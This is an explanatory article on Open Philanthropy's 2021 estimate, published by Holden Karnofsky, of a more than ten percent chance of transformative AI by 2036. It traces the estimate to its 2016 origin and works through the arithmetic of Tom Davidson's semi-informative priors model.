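# Open Philanthropy's 2021 estimate of a more than ten percent chance of transformative AI by 2036

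## What was claimed, by whom, and about what

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaking organisation, has used the term since 2016, and its staff wrote several long reports on when such AI might arrive. In September 2021 Holden Karnofsky, then the organisation's co-chief executive, summarised the findings of those reports and of a survey of AI researchers in a table. Alongside it he published an overall estimate, which included a more than ten percent chance of transformative AI by 2036.

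In *AI Timelines* (2021), Karnofsky estimated that transformative AI had a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about a 50% chance by 2060 and about a two-thirds chance by 2100. The post appeared on Karnofsky's blog, Cold Takes, and a copy went up on the Effective Altruism Forum on September 7. Karnofsky had already listed the same three figures in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) on August 17.

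Both posts belong to *The "most important century" blog post series*, in which Karnofsky argues that the 21st century could be the most important in human history, because advanced AI could speed up science and technology enough to produce a deeply unfamiliar world. Much of that argument depends on the timing estimate. In the August post, Karnofsky estimates that if transformative AI arrives, there is at least a 50% chance that humans as we know them soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happens, he gives at least a 50% chance that whatever takes over can create a stable civilisation across the galaxy. Multiplying his two-thirds estimate for transformative AI by these two minimum probabilities gives one in six, and halving that estimate would halve the result.

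The three headline figures are cumulative, so the 50% for 2060 includes the chance of transformative AI by 2036. If the first figure is exactly 10%, then 40 percentage points fall between 2036 and 2060, about 17 fall between 2060 and 2100, and the remaining third covers every later date and the possibility that it never arrives. For a world still without transformative AI, the yearly chance is then about 0.7% until 2036, 2.4% from then until 2060, and 1% for the rest of the century. On that reading, arrival by 2036 would be unusually early, and the middle of the century is the likely time. If the first figure is 20% instead, the first two rates become 1.5% and 1.9%, which are nearly equal. The shape of the forecast therefore depends on how far above 10% the first figure is, which Karnofsky did not say.

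### Whose estimate it was

Karnofsky wrote in the first person and called the figures "my overall conclusion" from a number of technical reports. Open Philanthropy had produced many of the reports to guide its longtermist grants, which it chooses for their effect on the far future. Karnofsky disclosed this and his position as Open Philanthropy's co-CEO directly below the table.

The estimate is not formally Open Philanthropy's own. In a 2024 list of staff writings on AI, the organisation stated that the writings do not represent an "institutional view" and that no such view exists, because staff and grantees often disagree. However, in an undated note on what it means by transformative AI, Open Philanthropy wrote of "our view" that such AI has a reasonable chance of coming within decades, and gave the chance as 10% or more by 2036, a figure that goes back to 2016. In November 2025, Open Philanthropy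 announced that its new name was Coefficient Giving (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

The group behind the reports was small. Coefficient Giving reported in *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021* that it had made one new hire for this work, Tom Davidson, and that the area was very hard to hire for. In his acknowledgements for the series, Karnofsky credits Davidson and Ajeya Cotra above all, then Nick Beckstead, Joe Carlsmith and David Roodman from the same team, and reports by Katja Grace and Luke Muehlhauser. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, thanks Beckstead for prompting the work and Cotra, Carlsmith, Grace, Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and Roodman for comments. The people who supplied most of the table's other numbers, and the person who combined them, had therefore commented on Davidson's report before it came out, though colleagues normally read each other's drafts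 and three academics also reviewed the report.

### What "more than 10%" means

The figures are subjective probabilities, which measure how strongly a person believes something given what that person knows. Davidson states that the probabilities in the report are "reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances". Nobody can get a probability like this by counting cases, because the arrival of transformative AI by 2036 is a single event that either happens or doesn't.

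In another Cold Takes post, *Bayesian Mindset*, Karnofsky describes a way to find such a number using a hypothetical ticket that pays $100 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. The most you would pay for the ticket and the least you would sell it for, each divided by $100, are the low and high ends of your probability. His example is fully self-driving cars being on the market by 2030. He would not pay $80 for that ticket or sell it for $20, so he put the probability between 20% and 80%, and would use 50% as a single number until someone did more analysis.

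Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at more than 10%. Unlike an estimate of about 10%, this does not rule out a much higher chance, such as 30%. The only upper limit comes from his estimate of about 50% by 2060, because the chance by 2036 cannot exceed the chance by 2060. His published figures are therefore consistent with any chance by 2036 from just over 10% to about 50%.

The figures for 2060 and 2100 are best guesses, while the figure for 2036 is a lower bound. A lower bound is easier to defend, because evidence that the chance is higher doesn't contradict it. It can also be enough for a funder. If a 10% chance already justifies the grants, it matters little whether the real figure is 12% or 25%. But the lower bound doesn't show how far above 10% Karnofsky thought the chance was.

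What happens by 2036 will not show whether the estimate was right either. If the year passes without transformative AI, a forecaster who said 10% will have seen the outcome they gave a 90% chance. The usual test of such forecasts is calibration, which means checking whether the things a person calls 30% likely happen about 30% of the time, and this requires many forecasts.

### Four milestones

The inputs to the estimate do not all concern the same event. Four terms matter, and they overlap without coinciding.

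The definition of *transformative AI* rests on its effects. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, first gave the rough version, a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution or larger, and then a more detailed one that a system can satisfy in any of three ways:

- It could do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that goes on to drive a transition of that size.
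- It could do, unaided and for about what people cost, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of its wages.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

Open Philanthropy's note on the term "transformative AI" reports that most people who encounter the definition think it means a much smaller change than it does, like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business talk. The note's author charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. On these measures, the change that followed the industrial revolution dwarfs the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and both world wars. The whole change need not be visible by 2036, though. The author suggests that by 1810 the industrial revolution's eventual effects may have been all but guaranteed while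 most of them still lay ahead, and that AI could lock in a transition in the same way.

In the 2021 posts Karnofsky mostly used a looser phrase, AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compared four published definitions of transformative AI and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. Karnofsky's stricter definition has a historical benchmark, the industrial revolution, but they thought it unclear what would count as comparable. They still favoured the term because a system could have enormous effects without thinking like a human.

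Karnofsky's narrower target is PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement). *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* defines it as AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology, whether as one system or as a collection of systems with different jobs. Karnofsky used the term partly to avoid arguments about general intelligence, which he did not think the case required.

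Davidson's report defines artificial general intelligence (*AGI*) as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost.

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed AI researchers about *high-level machine intelligence*, which they defined as arriving when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They deliberately made this definition stricter than the one in an earlier survey, which required only a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

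The definitions would classify some hypothetical systems differently. Programs that could read the scientific literature, form hypotheses, run experiments and design better versions of themselves, but could not run a shop or write a decent novel, would be PASTA and very probably transformative AI, but neither AGI nor high-level machine intelligence. Programs that did all the world's intellectual work at human wages, with no robots able to fold laundry or operate on a patient, would meet Davidson's definition of AGI but not the survey's definition of high-level machine intelligence. If the same programs cost ten times as much as people, they would meet neither definition, but the definition of PASTA sets no limit on cost. A leap in automated surveillance might transform the world without advancing science, which would make it transformative AI but not PASTA.

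The rough definition of transformative AI depends on the AI's effect on the world, so an AGI that nobody used would not qualify. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that anything meeting the more demanding definitions would "likely (though not definitely)" be transformative.

### The summary table

Karnofsky's table has six rows in two groups. One group gives estimates of when transformative AI will come, and the other concerns the burden of proof, meaning how strong the evidence must be before a claim this unusual deserves belief.

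| Group | Question | What Karnofsky took from it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability estimates | What do AI researchers expect? | About 20% by 2036, 50% by 2060, 70% by 2100; much later dates when the question has slightly different wording |
| Probability estimates | What would it cost to train an AI model as big as a human brain on the hardest human tasks, and when will someone be able to afford it? | More than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055, about 80% by 2100 |
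| Burden of proof | Is it not unlikely that any given century is the most important one? | There are many reasons to think this century special before looking at AI |
| Burden of proof | What would one forecast from past effort and the lack of success so far? | 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060, 20% by 2100 |
| Burden of proof | Is growth of the world economy above 30% a year plausible by 2100? | Economics gives no good reason to dismiss transformative AI this century; one projection of past growth reaches such rates between 2043 and 2065 |
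| Burden of proof | Have people overhyped AI before? | Yes, mainly from 1956 to 1973, though later accounts commonly exaggerate the hype |

The row on past effort gives a probability for each of the three headline years, as the survey row does, but it is grouped with the burden of proof because Karnofsky treated it as a starting point, to be revised once the details of AI were considered. Three rows therefore give a figure for 2036 (about 20%, more than 10%, and 8%), and only the 8% is below Karnofsky's floor. The "more than 10%" in the row on training costs matches the headline's wording, and that row gives a median date of 2055 where the others give a probability for 2060.

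The table also combines estimates for different milestones. The survey row concerns high-level machine intelligence, which Karnofsky calls "human-level machine intelligence" in a footnote, and the row on past effort concerns AGI. In the same footnote, Karnofsky acknowledges that the table simplifies by presenting "one unified set of probabilities", and writes that all of them refer to something at least as capable as PASTA, so if anything they should understate the chance of PASTA. A harder milestone cannot arrive before an easier one that it includes, so if machines that can do every task have a 20% chance of existing by 2036, machines that can do the tasks of research have at least that chance. In the August post, Karnofsky similarly wrote that the 8% could be higher for transformative AI if something like PASTA is possible without AGI.

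Karnofsky did not quantify the understatement or consider it a major issue. The ordering is best supported for the survey's milestone, since "every task" clearly includes research. It is slightly weaker for AGI, because Davidson's definition covers only cognitive tasks, and some of the human work that advances science is manual laboratory work.

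## Where the year 2036 and the ten percent came from

The year 2036 and the ten percent both come from a post Karnofsky wrote in May 2016, five years before the 2021 case. He introduced the term "transformative AI" there and put the chance of such AI within the next 20 years, or by 2036, at 10% or more. Muehlhauser's history of past AI forecasts was the only research behind the six rows of the 2021 table that already existed.

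Karnofsky called the 10% figure moderately robust, meaning that he was fairly but not highly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would also arrive at 10% or more. He was highly confident that it would arrive at 1% or more.

The 20-year window came from a funder's needs rather than from a model of AI progress that singled out 2036. Karnofsky explained in a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that philanthropy often takes a very long time to pay off, so a philanthropist should treat something that might happen within 20 years as urgent.

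Karnofsky wrote that without the 10% estimate, risks from advanced AI would probably still have been a focus area for Open Philanthropy, but not such a high priority. In 2016 the organisation was making a bigger bet on this cause than on any other, mostly in senior staff time, which was scarcer than money. Karnofsky had once thought that early technical safety work would probably be useless, because AI methods would have changed completely by the time it mattered. That objection is weaker if transformative AI might be less than 20 years away.

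### Surveys and hardware trends

Karnofsky started with expert surveys and trends in computing, which he thought readers would expect to find most useful, although he gave them much less weight than the later evidence. Muehlhauser had reviewed both for Open Philanthropy. He set most of the surveys aside because their respondents were mostly not AI scientists, were enthusiasts for human-level AI, or were not chosen by any objective criterion. The exception was the part of a 2014 survey by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom that went to the 100 most cited living AI scientists. It asked them for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a machine could carry out most human professions.

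| Chance that the machine exists | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2024 | 2034 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2072 |
| 90% | 2070 | 2168 |

Drawing a straight line between the 10% and 50% dates gives a rough probability for 2036 of about 28% using the median dates and 12% using the mean dates, which a few very late answers make later. Both are above 10%, though the second only slightly. Karnofsky also considered this milestone harder to reach than transformative AI in most respects, which would make the probability of transformative AI higher than these figures.

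He still had major reservations. He believed respondents were giving off-the-cuff answers without breaking the question into parts that someone could investigate. People who work on AI may also be unusually optimistic about it, which would make their dates too early. But they may have been projecting past progress forward without allowing for the field's rapid growth in funding and researchers at the time, which would make their dates too late.

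Muehlhauser also worried that people who have no idea when a technology will arrive may tend to say 10 to 50 years, because anything sooner seems unreasonable and anything later seems overconfident. In a collection of published forecasts, the median date appeared to have become later by about one year each year. If forecasters do default to that range, a survey will produce dates a few decades away whatever the real prospects are.

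On hardware, Muehlhauser cited several estimates, collected by the research group AI Impacts, of when a computer as powerful as a human brain would become affordable. One method implied that such computing power already cost about $3 an hour, while others gave dates from around 2019 to 2087. Estimates of how much computation the brain performs differed by many orders of magnitude, and most AI scientists Muehlhauser had spoken to expected software to be the main obstacle. He placed very little weight on these projections, and Karnofsky agreed that they had very limited relevance.

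Muehlhauser also noted that the projections roughly agreed with the surveys, but he did not count this as independent confirmation because well-known hardware forecasts may have influenced the experts' answers. His own 70% confidence interval for human-level AI ran from 10 to 120 years, and he called even this wide range unstable.

### The core open problems

Karnofsky gave most weight to private discussions with a small group of technical advisers. Of these advisers, he talked most with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt.

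The main question in these discussions was how AI progress would happen. If the brain uses a different algorithm for each kind of thinking, researchers may need very many specialised insights. They could need separate solutions for reading the scientific literature, choosing a good question and designing an experiment. If the brain instead reuses a few general algorithms, a few breakthroughs could bring progress on all of these at once. Karnofsky thought the evidence from neuroscience and AI was compatible with both possibilities.

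Recent results had made the second look more plausible to him. Between 2010 and 2015, the best error rate in a standard image recognition contest fell from 28.2% to 3.6%, compared with 5.1% for a trained human. In March 2016, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a top Go player, in four games out of five. Both successes used deep learning, which trains large layered networks on data. Researchers were applying it to more and more tasks. Karnofsky saw a real possibility that further work on deep learning, perhaps with one to three more breakthroughs of similar scope, would be enough for transformative AI.

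To examine this possibility, the advisers listed "core open problems", important kinds of human reasoning that researchers had not yet reproduced in machines. Open Philanthropy then brought them together with three other early-career researchers, and the six kept refining the list. Karnofsky concluded from their work that the number of problems wasn't clearly large, and that many of them might share solutions or be solved by improvements in deep learning. He also concluded that none clearly required decades of trial and error or a better understanding of the brain, but that some, such as unsupervised learning (learning from data that nobody has labelled), could still turn out to be very hard and slow the field dramatically.

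At the end of this exercise, Karnofsky reported that the combined views of the people working on the list implied a 10% or greater chance of transformative AI within 20 years. He didn't publish their individual estimates or a method for combining them, so readers can't tell whether they agreed closely or whether one or two confident people raised the combined figure.

Karnofsky disclosed that his three main advisers were close friends he had met through the charity evaluator GiveWell and the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. He acknowledged that they were fairly junior and not a representative sample of researchers, and that he risked relying on them too heavily. According to a footnote in the copy on the Open Philanthropy website, Amodei and Olah worked at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, and Steinhardt was a doctoral student at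 Stanford. Karnofsky defended his reliance on them by saying that he considered all three to be at the cutting edge of the field, and that friendship had given him access to long, detailed discussions he could not have had with anyone else.

He also explained why outsiders could not check this part of the argument. He had not shared the list, and even readers who had it would struggle to judge whether the problems were well chosen or how likely anyone was to solve them. His confidence depended on his view, formed over many conversations, that the advisers were strong researchers who thought carefully about what was hard for machines and accurately reported what others in the field believed. He could only suggest that readers who wanted to reach the same view build similar relationships of trust or become technical experts. Readers could check the surveys and hardware trends, but he did not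 think this evidence was enough to justify the estimate.

Open Philanthropy looked for criticism outside this circle. It approached 35 researchers it did not already know well, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and spoke with 25 of them. About three quarters of the 25 were tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories. Karnofsky found fewer strong sceptics than he had expected, although a few prominent researchers he thought might be highly sceptical declined to talk. Most of those who took part had not spent much time on the questions. The conversations could therefore have exposed an obvious mistake, but they were a weak test of a number that depended on months of detailed discussion. In the companion post, Karnofsky still listed the danger of an "echo chamber" among his reservations.

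### The reply to Pascal's mugging

In the thought experiment Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises you an enormous reward in exchange for your wallet. If the reward is large enough, even a tiny chance that the stranger is telling the truth seems to make handing over the wallet worthwhile. Karnofsky had previously criticised arguments of this kind, including arguments for funding work on AI risk. He held that a probability isn't reasonably high just because nobody can prove it is very low. His own 10% could be criticised in the same way, since nobody could prove that it should be lower.

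He replied that this number came from a real investigation. Open Philanthropy had put great effort into the question and had, he believed, explored essentially every available angle. He said the estimate would have been lower if the list of core problems had been longer and more varied, or if the advisers had given lower estimates. Surveys with much later dates, or hardware trends showing that computers were still several decades from matching the brain, would also have lowered it, though to a lesser degree.

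He then argued that he could tell a 10% chance from a smaller one, and gave two examples of developments he thought had a 5% chance or less of happening within 20 years. One was meat grown from stem cells competing with ordinary meat. The other was a drug reaching the market that worked against many kinds of cancer and was about as effective as Gleevec, a successful leukaemia drug. He thought both might look about as likely as transformative AI to someone who had not investigated.

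A footnote excludes cases in which advances in AI are a main cause of the meat or the drug. Without that exclusion, the estimates would have been hard to reconcile. AI that can do the work of scientists could produce the drug itself, so a 10% chance of such AI would add to the drug's 5% chance.

Finally, Karnofsky thought it would take at least 6 to 12 months of further investigation, or new information, to bring his estimate below 10%.

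The list of findings that would have changed his mind is the strongest part of this reply, because a made-up number would not depend on any findings. But the two findings he considered most important were the private ones. The comparisons with meat and medicine show that he didn't give 10% to every exciting technology, but they can't show that 10% was right for AI.

The figures depend partly on a contrast between AI and stem-cell meat. Karnofsky could name slow steps on the way to stem-cell meat, such as long experiments and regulatory approval, but no equivalent for AI. That may be because few obstacles exist, or because nobody understands the problem well enough to see them. Karnofsky accepted that there could be many core problems his advisers had not thought of.

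One passage also comes close to the reasoning Karnofsky rejected. He wrote that there was no solid basis for estimating the chance of transformative AI in the coming decades, and also that he could identify no solid justification for a figure below 10%. If no estimate has a solid basis, then 5% needs no more justification than 10%. The case for 10% over 5% therefore has to depend on the private discussions, so an outside reader again has to rely on Karnofsky's judgement of his advisers.

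### From "within 20 years" to "by 2036"

By 2019, Open Philanthropy staff were writing the claim with a fixed date, so the deadline stayed the same as time passed. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, explained in a footnote that "by 2036" meant 20 years from the original prediction.

In the same year, Karnofsky announced a programme of "worldview investigations" in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*. It would examine debatable beliefs that strongly influenced the organisation's choice of causes, and his example was a nontrivial chance of transformative AI by 2036. Researchers would write up the arguments for and against each belief so that outsiders could criticise them. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he recalled that the earlier reasoning had consisted of informal conversations and circulating documents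 that a sceptic could not properly examine. Making such a large bet on that basis had felt "very unhealthy" to him.

In 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, a podcast interview from early 2021, Cotra explained that in 2018 and early 2019 Open Philanthropy was planning to expand its giving greatly and needed to decide which causes to fund. The timing of transformative AI seemed to be the most urgent factual question affecting that decision, and staff wanted a firmer answer than the 2016 conversations could provide.

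The programme began with several questions about AI risk, but the work was slower than expected. In *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, Karnofsky reported that the team had narrowed its work to the question of whether there was a strong case for a reasonable likelihood of transformative AI within the next couple of decades. Three write-ups were then in progress.

Davidson's report shows most directly that the year 2036 came from an earlier estimate by Karnofsky. Davidson focuses on the end of 2036 "for concreteness and historical reasons", and explains in a footnote that Karnofsky had estimated a chance above 10% of transformative AI within 20 years. Using 2036 makes the report's result easier to compare with that estimate. Davidson adds that the method can just as easily give a probability for any other period.

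### Did the reports test the guess or inherit it?

One reading of this history is that Karnofsky made a guess in 2016, recognised that nobody else could examine the evidence for it, and paid researchers to find out whether it was right. Another is that his guess determined which date and threshold the researchers would consider important, and that their reports then gave public reasons for what the organisation already believed.

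The results give some support to the idea of a genuine test. Davidson's central estimate for 2036 was 8%, below the threshold, and Open Philanthropy published it. In the interview, Cotra gave 12% to 15% for 2036, down from an earlier guess of perhaps 20% or 25%. Her figure was still above the threshold, but a researcher who was only looking for support would have had little reason to lower it. Karnofsky had also said in advance that he would count a change of mind as a major benefit of the programme.

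Other evidence suggests that the guess shaped the work. Asking whether there is a strong case for a reasonable likelihood addresses only one side of the question. Cotra explained that much of her report tried to convince sceptical academics that it was reasonable to assign a substantial chance to very powerful AI arriving soon. Her method also began with Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. In 2015 and 2016, Paul Christiano and Amodei were working out how to improve on older forecasts based on the brain's computing power, and Cotra at first expected only to evaluate the advisers' arguments. Amodei contributed to both her report and the 2016 discussions, so the two are not fully independent.

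A researcher's existing opinion about the probability of AGI can also affect the result of Davidson's method. Davidson sometimes chose inputs partly by judging what probability of AGI would be reasonable, then adjusted both the inputs and that judgement until they were consistent. This is a common way to reason when evidence is thin.

Inheriting the date did little harm, because a forecast that covers the whole century has to give some probability for 2036, and readers can look at other years too. The threshold is more of a problem. Cotra described "at least 10%" as deliberately cautious, and several of her colleagues had best guesses above her 12% to 15%. New estimates can easily exceed a cautious threshold. Davidson's estimate was below the threshold, but Karnofsky treated it only as a starting point, so it did not count against the claim.

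The reports were a real but mild test of the 2016 claim, since they could have undermined it and one of them gave a slightly lower probability. They also changed the basis of the public case. The private discussions of core problems, which had carried the most weight in 2016, are not listed in the 2021 table. By then Karnofsky could offer reports for readers to examine and criticise, and he reached the same threshold for the same year.

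### What it meant to keep the threshold at ten percent

By September 2021, about 15 of the original 20 years remained. A forecaster who still gives the same probability for the same date has, in one sense, become more optimistic about progress, because the event has less time to happen.

Suppose that transformative AI has the same chance, *p*, of arriving each year if it has not arrived already. The chance of 20 years without it is then (1 − *p*)²⁰. Setting this equal to 90% gives a yearly chance of about 0.53%. After five years without transformative AI, the chance that it arrives in the remaining 15 is 1 − 0.9^(15/20), or about 7.6%. To bring that back to 10%, the yearly chance has to rise by a third, to about 0.70%.

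An increase of that size would not be hard to defend. Cotra observed that GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had led many academics to expect powerful AI much sooner. The increase is also smaller if the yearly chance rose over time. If it started at zero in 2016 and grew by the same amount each year, the first five years would account for little of the original 10%, and about 9.4% would remain for the last 15.

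These calculations treat both figures as exactly 10%, but Karnofsky gave 10% as a minimum each time. If his estimate in 2016 was about 13%, an unchanged yearly chance would leave 10% for the remaining 15 years, and if it was 20%, about 15% would be left. He could then have repeated the minimum in 2021 without becoming more optimistic about the pace of AI progress, or even after becoming somewhat less so. Cotra's remark that the original figure was cautious makes this a realistic possibility, so the two minimums don't show whether his expectations rose, fell or stayed the same between 2016 and 2021.

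## Estimating from past effort alone: eight percent by 2036

The 8% for 2036 in Karnofsky's table comes from Davidson's attempt to estimate the chance of AGI without using any information about what AI systems can do. Suppose a person went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that most people treat as the start of AI research. Every year this person learns only how many people work on AI, how much computing power they use, and whether anyone has built AGI yet. Davidson asked what probability of AGI by the end of 2036 this person could reasonably assign in 2021.

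This approach avoids the disputed questions of how to build AGI and how far researchers have come. Davidson called the result a semi-informative prior. A prior is the probability someone holds before looking at particular evidence, in this case the record of what AI research has achieved.

### Laplace's rule of succession

Davidson began with a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for someone who knows only that the sun has risen on each of the past *N* days. Three sunrises in three days shouldn't make anyone certain of a fourth, so the observed frequency of 100% is too high an estimate. Laplace assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising every day, and that before the first day every value of this chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *N* sunrises, the probability of another is then (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). You get the same answer by adding one imaginary success and one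 imaginary failure to the record and calculating the share of successes.

To apply the rule to AGI, treat each year of research as a trial and each year without AGI as a failure. There were 64 failures by the end of 2020, so the chance of success in 2021 is 1/66. If 2021 also fails, the chance in 2022 is 1/67, and so on. The probability that all 16 years from 2021 to 2036 fail is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 0.80,

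which leaves about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

Davidson thought this was much too high. In 1956, Laplace's rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years, although ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. The rule counts only past failure as a reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year, whereas a sensible person would have had doubts from the start. Because the rule's estimate starts far too high, it is still too high after 64 years without AGI.

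The early predictions also depend on an arbitrary choice of how long a trial is assumed to last. The chance of AGI in the first decade is 83% if a trial lasts two years and 99% if it lasts a month, because Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success however short it is.

### Four inputs and a formula

Davidson kept the idea of repeated trials but let the user choose four inputs:

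- The *start date* is when serious attempts began. Earlier failures do not count.
- The *definition of a trial* sets the unit of effort, such as a year.
- The *first-trial probability* is the chance of success on the first unit of effort, before anyone has seen a failure.
- The number of *virtual successes* sets how slowly the estimate falls as failures accumulate.

If the first-trial probability is 1/*N*, there are *v* virtual successes, and *n* trials have failed, the chance of success on the next trial is

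1/(*N* + *n*/*v*).

The formula extends Laplace's imaginary record to *v* successes in *vN* trials, a success rate of 1/*N*. Adding *n* real failures changes the rate to *v*/(*vN* + *n*), which is the formula above. Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2 and *v* is 1.

To choose *v*, Davidson considered how much a run of failures should lower the estimated chance of success. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 50 years pass without success. The yearly chance then falls to 1/150 with one virtual success, 1/600 with a tenth of one, and 1/105 with ten. He thought the drop to 1/600 was too large, because 50 failures are not surprising when each year has a 1% chance. Ten virtual successes seemed to make the estimate change too little, since even 100 failures would lower it only to 1/110. He preferred values of *v* between 0.5 and 1 and mostly used 1.

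In his central case for calendar years, the start date is 1956, the first-trial probability is 1/300 and there is one virtual success. After 64 failures, the chance of success in 2021 is 1/364. By 2036, if every year before it has failed, the chance is 1/379. The probability of AGI by the end of 2036 is therefore

1 − (363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379) = 1 − 363/379 ≈ 4.2%.

With one virtual success, a shorter formula gives the same result. If *m* trials remain, the chance that at least one succeeds is *m*/(*N* − 1 + *n* + *m*), which here is 16/(299 + 64 + 16). *N* − 1 is also the number of trials it takes to reach a 50% chance of success, so with a first-trial probability of 1/300, someone in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within 299 years.

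In this case, 64 years of failure reduce the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. The 4% estimate is low mostly because it assumes from the start that AGI is hard to develop. The start date matters little for the same reason. Moving it to 2000, around when a billion dollars could first buy computing power comparable to a human brain's, raises the result from 4.2% to 4.8%.

### Where 1/300 came from

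Davidson chose the first-trial probability by comparing AGI with four groups of other achievements, which forecasters call reference classes.

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | How informative Davidson found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; conservative estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most informative |
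| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter assumption | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

For ambitious technologies, Davidson listed 11 major advances in science and engineering, which took a median of 75 years to complete. Because the list left out fields that failed, he also made a conservative estimate that allowed for them, giving a field like AI a 25% chance of reaching its goal in 100 years. This corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/300. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, he favoured giving AGI at least a 5% chance in the first 50 years of effort, which in the model implies at least a 1% chance by 2036.

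Two of the other classes limit how high the estimate can be. AGI cannot be more likely to arrive in a given year than transformative technology of any kind, and Davidson assumed that history contained only two transformative developments. He also assumed that scientific fields were trying to build ten transformative technologies in 2020. If each had a high chance of success, the model would predict several such technologies per decade, but he expected fewer than one every 20 years.

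The best data was on the mathematical conjectures. AI Impacts had found that an unsolved conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year of research. But Davidson doubted that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI.

He called all of these arguments "fairly weak", because the comparison was doubtful, the data were poor, or both. He had spent most of the project on the framework rather than on collecting data, and he used no formula to combine the four classes. He preferred a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as a single figure. He thought reasonable people could differ from his number for each class by a factor of three or more.

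Differences of that size matter a great deal:

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI within 100 years of 1956 | Chance of AGI by 2036, given none by 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 67% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 9% | 1.5% |
| 1/3,000 | 3% | 0.5% |

*Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an explanation of the model by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, also stresses how much the conclusions depend on the choice of reference classes. A commenter on the LessWrong copy went further and called the model "useless", arguing that nobody can say what the first trial at building AGI was, let alone give it a sensible probability.

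The middle column of the table partly addresses this objection. A person can estimate how likely a serious field is to reach a very ambitious goal within a century, and convert that into a first-trial probability, without forming an opinion about 1957 in particular. That question at least makes sense, but it can't be answered precisely from history. Someone who thinks the chance was one in two, rather than the one in four that Davidson's figure implies, will get about 9% for 2036 instead of 4%.

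It is also hard to choose the starting probability from the viewpoint of 1956. Davidson knew the field had failed for 64 years, and in reply to a reader he accepted that this might have influenced the range he favoured. If it did, the calculation counts the same failures twice, once in the low starting probability and again in the formula, and the result is too low.

### Counting researchers and computing power instead of years

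When each calendar year is one trial, a year counts the same whether ten people or ten thousand are working on AI. Davidson therefore tried a second definition, in which a trial is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI. He used percentages because he was unsure even of the order of magnitude of the effort that AGI would take. If each researcher-year counted equally, a fast-growing field would get through most of the plausible range of effort in about 20 years, and the model would assign an unjustifiably high probability to AGI in that time.

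This version needs a growth rate for an ordinary field, since the first-trial probability of 1/300 came from comparisons with other fields. Davidson used 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of American researchers from 1930 to 2014. For AI he used 11%, based on the growth in peer-reviewed papers over the previous 20 years. At these rates, each year of AI research counts as about two and a half years of progress in an ordinary field, so the 64 past years count as about 159 failures and the 16 remaining years as about 40 trials. The short formula gives 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or about 8%.

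Faster growth means more failed trials in the past as well as more trials in the future, but overall it doubles the estimate. The growth rates are uncertain. Estimates for AI ranged from 3% to 21% a year, which would give a probability of 3% to 11% by 2036. If an ordinary field grows by 8.6% a year instead of 4.3%, the central estimate falls from 8% to 5%.

In a third version, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to train an AI system. Davidson took GPT-3 as the largest system in 2020, at an estimated cost of $4.6 million. He used a forecast from a draft of Ajeya Cotra's report that computing would become 100 times cheaper by 2036, and considered two possible costs for the largest training run by then, $100 million and $100 billion. Those runs would use about 2,000 and 2 million times as much computation as GPT-3's.

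He also needed a first-trial probability for computation, and tried four approaches:

| Approach | Chance by 2036 if the largest run costs $100 million | Chance by 2036 if the largest run costs $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Convert from the researcher-year version | 7% | 13% |
| Even chance of AGI by the computation a brain performs in 30 years | 9% | 16% |
| Even chance of AGI by the computation performed in all animal nervous systems during evolution | 13% | 22% |
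| Spread most of the probability evenly between a low and a high amount of computation | 15% | 29% |

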